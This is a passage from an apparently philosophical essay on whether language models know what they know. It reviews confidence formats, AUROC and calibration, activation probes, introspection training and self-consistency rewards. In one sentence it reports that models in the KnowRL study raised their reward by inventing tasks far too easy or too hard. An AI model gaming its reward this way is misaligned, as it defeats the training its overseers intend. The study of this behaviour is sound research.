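None of the KK principles requires a particular way of learning that one knows something. In the example of the forgotten history course, Jean could learn from her teacher that she knew the date of Elizabeth's death, even though the teacher had no special access to Jean's mind. If a model can reliably work out from general cues that it knows something, it may have second-order knowledge too.

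Singh and colleagues' criticism is compatible with this, because they argue only against the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their internal states. They accept that models could more easily meet the requirements of views on which we learn about our own minds by inference, or by Byrne's transparent method of thinking about the world.

The transparent method also complicates the idea of privileged access. Ruth can get from Tom's address to the conclusion that she knows it, but her neighbour can't conclude that Ruth knows the address just because Tom lives there. So Ruth can learn about herself in a way nobody else can, even though she doesn't look inward. An outsider can, however, run the same program as a model and see what answer it gives. If privileged access requires reaching a conclusion with less computation than an outsider would need, a model that answers a question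 and concludes that it knows the answer may have no such access. But whether its conclusion is knowledge can hardly depend on how much computation someone else would need to reach it.

Privileged access matters more for whether positional KK holds without exceptions. Suppose a model judges whether it knows something only by how hard the question would be for models in general. It might correctly conclude that it knows the capital of France. But suppose it also knows the number of the bus between two villages, because the timetable appeared many times in its training text. The question looks hard, so the model would conclude that it doesn't know. Unless it has another way to tell, it knows the number without being in a position to know that it does.

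General cues also mislead a model about easy questions. If it concludes that it knows the answer to every question that looks easy, it will sometimes be wrong, and on a strict view of safety, even its correct conclusions might then not count as knowledge. The seriousness of this problem depends on how often the model gets easy-looking questions wrong. A useful experiment would concentrate on generally hard questions that the model answers correctly and generally easy ones that it gets wrong.

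### Changing only the way of asking

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, gave five small Qwen2.5 models 3,000 factual or mathematical questions each and measured their confidence in three formats. The models gave a number from 0 to 100 in one format, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea" in another, and chose whether to answer or pass in the third.

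If the three formats measure the same thing, they should rank the questions by confidence in roughly the same order. The researchers set in advance a minimum rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 means that two formats produce the same order. The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and passing, and 0.247 between labels and passing.

The models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 26.8% of these cases when they had the option. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored nothing. At 90% confidence, answering earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points on average, so a model that really had this confidence should answer to maximize its expected score. Passing gives a better expected score only when confidence is below two thirds. The models' stated confidence was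 therefore inconsistent with their decisions to pass, and an access table would need separate rows for the formats.

It's less clear that each format brings out a different judgement about what the model knows. When nearly all the numbers are close to 100, small accidental differences can decide which question ranks above another. The numerical format may therefore have measured hardly anything, which would explain its low correlations with the other two just as well.

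Smaller changes of wording have mixed effects. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies the parts of one three-billion-parameter model that most affect its stated confidence, then rewords the question in three ways, for example as "How certain are you that it is correct?". Six to eight of the ten most important parts stayed the same, so the process behind the answers was at least partly the same. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares only two prompts that ask a model to verify its own answers, but finds that the wording matters in some settings, especially on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

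Researchers can also vary the question by changing who seems to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same multiple-choice answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The answer is equally right or wrong in both cases, so it can't explain any difference in the model's confidence.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful way to check whether a model merely tends to give high numbers. The researchers keep the model's original answers to 99 trivia questions fixed. In one prompt they ask for the probability that an answer is correct. In another they ask for the probability that it is incorrect, and subtract that number from one to get a second estimate of the probability that it is correct. A model that gives high numbers whichever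 probability it is asked for will appear confident by the first method and doubtful by the second.

### More claims to know, but worse sorting

An example shows how to distinguish a better grasp of what one knows from a greater readiness to claim knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to only 100 of 200 questions. We ask it about all 200 using each of two prompts, A and B, neither of which affects what it knows.

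| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| "I know" on the 100 known questions | 60 | 95 |
| "I know" on the 100 unknown questions | 20 | 90 |
| Questions sorted correctly | 60 + 80 = 140 of 200 (70%) | 95 + 10 = 105 of 200 (52.5%) |
| Claims to know that are correct | 60 of 80 (75%) | 95 of 185 (about 51%) |

With prompt B, the model correctly claims to know the answers to 35 more questions. If we tested the model only on questions it knows, B would seem much better at bringing out second-order knowledge. But with B the model also falsely claims to know the answers to 70 more questions, and its claims separate the questions it knows from those it doesn't only slightly better than chance.

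We could even have produced B's totals from A's answers alone. With prompt A, the model says "I don't know" to 40 questions it can answer and 80 it can't. If we change seven out of every eight of these responses to "I know" at random, we add on average 35 correct claims and 70 false ones. This brings the totals to 95 correct claims and 90 false ones, the same as with prompt B. So B's totals give us no reason to think that the model can tell what it knows any better with prompt B than with prompt A.

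The percentage of questions sorted correctly can also be misleading, because it depends on the mix of known and unknown questions. Suppose there were 180 known and 20 unknown questions, and the model claimed to know the same proportion of each as before. It would sort 108 + 16 = 124 questions correctly (62%) with prompt A, and 171 + 2 = 173 (86.5%) with prompt B. B would seem much better, although the model would be no better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

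A third prompt, C, produces "I know" on 80 known and 20 unknown questions. This is a real improvement on A, because C produces more correct claims and no more false ones. Random changes that added 20 correct claims to A's results would also add 40 false ones. San's limit on introspective tests does not rule out a perfect score here, since it doesn't apply to finite lists of questions.

The comparison is harder if a prompt produces 80 correct claims and 40 false ones. That is better than random changes to A's answers would achieve, but the model may have ranked the questions by confidence just as before and only lowered its cut-off for claiming to know something. Researchers therefore often use AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. Here, this is the probability that a randomly chosen known question gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting as half.

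Calibration can improve with little improvement in discrimination, the ability to separate questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly. This happened with Kadavath and colleagues' worked examples. Confidence estimates can even be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared the models' labels, which they had converted into probabilities and recalibrated, with the agreement among ten sampled answers. The labels had a lower calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070, largely because they stayed close to the average success rate of 28%. But agreement among the samples was about twice as good at discrimination.

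A single correct "I know" is weak evidence that the model knows that it knows. With prompt B, the model claims to know the answers to nine out of ten questions it can't answer, so even when its claim is correct, it could easily have been false. If safety is necessary for second-order knowledge, the model's 95 correct claims almost certainly do not express such knowledge. Prompt A is better, but a quarter of the claims it produces are still false. Some of the correct ones might express second-order knowledge if the false ones were confined to a recognisable kind of question, such as those about recent events.

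Prompt C puts the model in a better position than prompt A to know what it knows, if we hold fixed which prompt the model gets. If we hold fixed only what the model has learned and let the prompt vary, its position may be the same under both prompts, just as Jack doesn't learn his neighbour's apartment number from being asked the right question. Prompt B does not put the model in a better position on either view.

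## When does better elicitation bring out second-order knowledge, and when does it create it?

Suppose a researcher asks a language model when Elizabeth I died, and it answers "1603" in 95 out of 100 samples. We can grant that it knows the date. But when the researcher asks whether it knows the date, it answers "no". She tries to change that answer, and she might succeed in any of three ways.

We can say that elicitation realises a position when the model comes to know something it was already in a position to know, as Ruth does when she stops to think about whether she knows Tom's address. Elicitation creates a position when the researcher puts the model in a position it wasn't in before, as Jean's teacher does by telling Jean that she knows the date. In outside discovery, the researcher learns that the model knows the date, but the model learns nothing.

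Suppose too that the model gets better at separating the questions it can answer from those it can't, and doesn't just say yes more often.

Kearl and Willard-Kyle's account lets us distinguish realising a position to know from creating one, because it makes what a model is in a position to know depend on which facts we hold fixed. If the model comes to know that it knows the date while those facts stay the same, then relative to them it was already in a position to know this. The facts that matter most here are the model's settings and what anyone has told it about its own performance. A change that affects neither realises a position the model was already in, while telling the model how well it performs creates a new one. Further training is harder to classify, because it alters the settings but may leave most of what the model has learned intact.

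| Intervention | What stays the same | What new information the model gets | Who ends up knowing that the model knows the date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | Settings and information | None, unless the wording is a hint | The model | Realises |
| Examples in the prompt | Settings | What sort of answer the researcher wants | The model | Realises, unless the examples report its own results |
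| Time to reason | Settings | Only what it works out itself | The model | Realises, if we let it reason |
| Judging its own samples | Settings | How far its answers agree | The model and anyone else who reads them | Borderline |
| Hearing its past accuracy | Settings | How often it is right | The model and whoever measured it | Creates |
| Further training | Perhaps most of what it has learned | Depends on the training data | The retrained model | Disputed |
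| An outside probe | Settings and answers | None | The researcher | Outside discovery |

### From rewording to a report card

Even rewording a question can give the model new information. If a researcher asks, "You obviously know when Elizabeth I died, don't you?", the model may say yes only because the researcher has told it that it knows. Asking "Would you get this question right?" avoids that problem.

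Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that examples get a model to attempt the right task, whereas step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already attempting. A prompt might pair easy questions with "I know" and impossible ones with "I don't know" to show the model what the researcher is asking for. But if she chose the examples by checking which questions this model gets right, they also give the model information about itself.

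With time to reason, the model might write that James I succeeded Elizabeth in 1603 and conclude that it knows when she died. Nobody has told it anything, but its written steps give it new evidence. So on Goldstein and Hawthorne's liberal conception, the model was in a position to know that it knew the date before it reasoned, but not on their conservative one, which holds present evidence fixed.

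The researcher could also show the model ten of its earlier answers, nearly all of them "1603", and ask whether it knows the date. Ruth could similarly learn that she knows Tom's address by watching herself write it on envelopes. If the model can draw the samples itself, it resembles Albert, who only has to walk to a window. Simion would say that it was only in a position to come to know. Agreement among the answers also doesn't guarantee that they are true, because a model that has picked up a common misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times.

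Telling the model that it gets this question right 95% of the time creates a position to know that it knows the answer, and there is some evidence that this position depends entirely on the record. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways in evaluations. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the actual rates when they saw an abstract description of an evaluation, and 0.19 when they saw their own measured history. Claude Sonnet 4, a different model, reached 0.28 when it read the same histories, so the models had no advantage in interpreting their own records. They may still learn about themselves this way, just as Jean does, but what they learn comes from the person who kept the record.

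### What a probe can find

A probe sometimes detects information that a model's answers do not show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, to three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it. They scored every answer with several methods. Some used only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it was to produce the answer or to call it true, and another used a probe of the model's activations. For each method, they measured the model's knowledge by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and counting how often the correct one scored higher.

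One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and a Gemma model had a 76% chance of answering "BMW" and a 1% chance of answering "Volvo". There were six different answers, two of them correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses"), so pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The correct answer scored higher in three of the eight pairs when answers were scored by the model's probability of producing them, in five when they were scored by its probability of calling them true, and in all eight when they were scored by the probe.

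The probe did better than every other score for each model and question type. It beat the best of them by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues had to train the probe on answers they had labelled right or wrong. But those were answers to other questions, so the probe can't have learned from them who makes the B58. The labels taught it how to read the model's activations, and the information about the bus very probably came from the model.

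This is evidence of hidden first-order knowledge, but second-order knowledge requires more, because ranking an answer first is not the same as judging it correct. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 of being correct, so a yes-or-no classification would mark even the top-ranked answer as wrong. The model also still outputs "BMW", whatever the probe's result. The information is inside the model, but reading it takes an instrument, as with blood pressure in Williamson's comparison.

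When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among a model's 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, a gain that came from the model and the probe together. If a researcher instead writes the probe's result into the prompt, she gives the model information about itself, which is one way to create a position to know that it knows.

A different kind of probe comes closer to second-order knowledge, because it predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on a model's own activations and on those of other models reading the same question. If a model has special information about what it knows, its own activations should predict its correctness better than other models' activations do.

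On full sets of questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage in predicting its success. But any two models tended to be both right or both wrong, on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe could therefore predict one model's success quite well just by detecting whether the question was hard for another. When the researchers considered only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations gave better predictions on the factual questions, for all three models and all three datasets, but still had no advantage on the mathematical ones.

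This makes sense if success in mathematics depends on features of the problem that any model can detect, while success with facts depends on what a particular model has stored. The comparison is also close to the test we wanted for the model that happens to know a village bus number, because it accounts for how hard a question is in general. But the advantage on facts was small, only about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. When the researchers added a model with 32 billion parameters, the advantage became less consistent on one of the three factual datasets. The results also don't show that the model itself can use the information the probe uses.

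### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour. For example, they gave a model an unfinished list of animals and asked it, without writing out any reasoning, what the second letter of its reply would be if it had to continue the list. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After 30,000 training examples, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

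An observer who saw enough examples might also learn to predict GPT-4o. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first one's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted Llama 3.1 70B correctly 31.8% of the time, whereas Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly only 36.6% of the time, so the gap isn't explained by Llama being the better predictor. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

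In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further to predict its own answers. On questions where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. If the model had been relying on memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old answers more often.

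So the facts the models reported about themselves do not seem to have come from the training examples. Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model works out what it would answer and then identifies a feature of that answer, such as its second letter.

The models could not, however, predict features of longer texts, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. The training did not consistently improve the models' performance on other tests of self-knowledge either.

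Predicting one's answer is also easier than knowing that one knows. Ruth's neighbour can predict that he will say Tom lives at number 12, even though he is wrong about the address. Likewise, our model could predict that its answer will be "1603" without being able to tell whether that date is right.

Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how their own answers would change if the prompt were different, and a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted those changes just as well as the other model itself did. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict that behaviour better than a different model's explanations do, even when the different model is stronger. The tasks differ enough that both results could be right, since a model may have special information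 about some of its answers and not others.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Binder and colleagues gave models thousands of correct answers to questions about themselves. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tested how well models could do without such answers. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, invented tasks that they judged feasible or infeasible for themselves. Each model then judged each task eight more times, and its reward was the proportion of these judgements that agreed with the majority verdict.

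After 30 rounds of this training, both models were more consistent. One test measured whether a model's verdict on a task matched the verdict it gave when it invented the task. Llama's score rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, and Qwen's from 39.2% to 48.3%. Both models also got better at sorting answerable questions from unanswerable ones in SelfAware, an independent dataset. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 56.1 to 63.1 for Llama and from 62.2 to 68.3 for Qwen. The gains reported in the paper's abstract, up to 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1, are relative to the starting scores.

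Kale and Dhami think that the models can already recognise their limits and that their method reinforces this ability. One reason to believe this is that hardly any information about those limits came from outside, apart from a few verified examples at the start. If the models became better at recognising their limits, they must have drawn mostly on what they already had.

But the reward depends on whether the model's judgements agree, not whether they are true. If our model denies in all eight judgements that it knows when Elizabeth died, it earns the highest possible reward even though all eight are wrong. If five judgements deny that it knows and three affirm it, the reward is 5/8, and the model can increase the reward by denying it every time. So training for agreement makes a model more accurate only where most of its judgements are already right, and in our example it would reinforce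 the mistake.

Kale and Dhami also had to filter out tasks that were far too easy or too hard, because the models could raise their reward by inventing them. The SelfAware results are better evidence because the models did not invent those questions. But a model may not know the answer to an answerable question, so even a perfect score would not show that it can tell what it knows.

### Can a model do what it never tries to do?

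Kale and Dhami claim that the ability was there all along, which raises the question of what it means for a model to have an ability it doesn't show. Harding and Sharadin answer that a model can do something if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. The conditions include the prompt and how the researcher draws samples. They use "trying" to mean only that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task.

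They propose a simple test for this. Suppose a model answers "57" when a user asks for the sum of 23 and 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, and should stay the same when the user rewords the question. Now suppose the user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. It again gives the correct sum, but it would also answer "57" if asked for the sum of 24 and 34, so it isn't trying to add.

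This test helps explain why our model denies knowing the date. If it says "I don't know" to every question, however easy, then it isn't trying to report what it knows, and its denial is no evidence that it can't. Perhaps its developers trained it to sound modest. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model on human preferences usually affects what it tries to do, not what it succeeds in doing when it tries. For example, such training makes models much less likely to produce hate speech, but users can still find prompts that elicit it. If our model instead correctly says that it knows most other famous dates, then it is also trying to report what it knows about Elizabeth, and getting it wrong.

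Accounts of this kind have trouble with anyone who is unable to try, as we saw with the woman who fears small red things. Harding and Sharadin consider a similar case in which training works so well that no prompt could make a model try to produce hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems more natural to say that it has lost the ability. The same goes for a model so modest that no prompt could make it try to report what it knows.

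Harding and Sharadin suggest an amendment. Under it, a model can do X if some other action Y is available to it and trying to do Y would normally result in its doing X. An action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. Suppose our modest model never reports that it knows anything, but plays a quiz in which wrong answers lose points. It answers the questions it knows and passes on the others. By trying to score points, it sorts what it knows from what it doesn't, so on the amended account it has that ability after all. This seems right, and it explains why it is worth asking a model in more than one way.

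However, the amendment brings back a problem that the original account solved. Suppose a researcher includes the correct sum in every prompt and tells the model to repeat it. On the original account, this doesn't show that the model can add, because it is only trying to repeat a number. But repeating a number is an action available to the model, and with these prompts it always produces the correct sum, so on the amended account the model can add. To avoid this, we have to rule out prompts that contain the answer. For second-order knowledge, this means ruling out prompts that tell the model which questions it gets right. The amended account therefore needs the same distinction as our table, between helping a model use what it has and giving it something new.

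Harding and Sharadin distinguish a model's general abilities from its abilities in a particular deployment. A company may add a hidden instruction to every conversation, telling its chatbot never to claim to know anything. The chatbot can't report what it knows if we hold that instruction fixed, but it may be able to if we hold only the model's settings fixed.

### Does training unlock the ability or install it?

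Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its settings and structure, so on their view further training produces a different model. Strictly speaking, the model that denied knowing the date never comes to know that it knows it, although its successor does. This sounds pedantic, since we don't say that Ruth becomes someone else when she learns something. They add that training can still be evidence about the original model, because if very little training is enough, the original probably had the ability already. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to elicit by the amount of computation required.

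Binder and colleagues' results further support the idea that training brings out an ability the model already has. The observer was trained on the same examples but predicted much less accurately, so the trained model must have used something not in the examples. When the model's behaviour changed, its predictions also changed to match. It is hard to see how training could have taught it about answers it had not yet started to give.

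This shows that the information came from the model, but not that the model could already use it. Before training, GPT-4o did only slightly better than the most common guess, and the other models did no better. Perhaps the models could not yet work out an answer and then report on it, and 30,000 examples taught them to. Likewise, lessons would have taught David Lewis Finnish, not brought out Finnish he already spoke. The training also did not carry over to other tests of self-knowledge, which suggests that the models learned a fairly narrow skill.

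A similar dispute concerns models that learn to solve reasoning problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes tasks that a model has practically no chance of solving, tasks it occasionally solves by luck, and tasks it solves reliably. We could apply the same distinction to our model before training. If no prompt got it to distinguish the questions whose answers it knows from the others, training probably installed the ability. If it already did so weakly and erratically, training may have strengthened an existing ability.

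An untrained model's occasional correct "I know" gives training something to strengthen only if the model says it more often about questions it can answer than about questions it can't. Counting how often the model says "I know" therefore can't tell us whether training brings out second-order knowledge or creates it, since the model may sometimes be right by chance. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that picks every word at random. It will eventually produce the right answer to any question, but we would say it has hardly any abilities.

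The evidence most plausibly suggests that a model has some information about its own answers before elicitation training, and that this training teaches it to use more of that information. If we hold fixed only what the model has learned about the world, then it was already in a position to know that it knows, and training helps it do so. If we also hold fixed how well it can use the information about its answers, then training puts it in that position. Training can also do this more crudely, by telling the model which questions it gets right, and experiments can detect when this happens.

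### How to find out

Suppose our researcher trains the model on 1,000 history questions, each labelled by whether the model answers it correctly. Afterwards, the model says it knows when Elizabeth died. If that question was among the 1,000, the model may only have memorised the label. So the researcher should test it on topics that were not in the training, such as chemistry and football.

Success on new topics is not enough, however. After training, the models in *Would this change your answer?* also did better on new kinds of prompt, but they had no advantage over an outsider. They may have learned something about how models of their type generally behave. A better test is to train a second model on the same labels and compare the two on questions that only one of them can answer, since Ashuach and colleagues found that the other questions hide the difference. If the first model does better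 on those questions, it is using information that the labels did not contain.

She should also reword the questions. If the model claims to know when Elizabeth died but denies knowing what year her reign ended, it has probably learned to react to certain words. But a model that says yes to everything would also give the same answer to every wording. As in Harding and Sharadin's test, the model's verdict must therefore stay the same when only the wording changes, and must change when she asks about something it doesn't know.

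The most revealing test would change what the model knows without training it further on claims about its own knowledge. For example, a researcher could teach it fifty obscure dates and weaken its knowledge of fifty others. If the model then claims to know the new dates and stops claiming to know the old ones, its claims depend on what it knows. If it still claims to know dates that it now gets wrong, its earlier training gave it a fixed set of claims about itself that no longer match what it knows.
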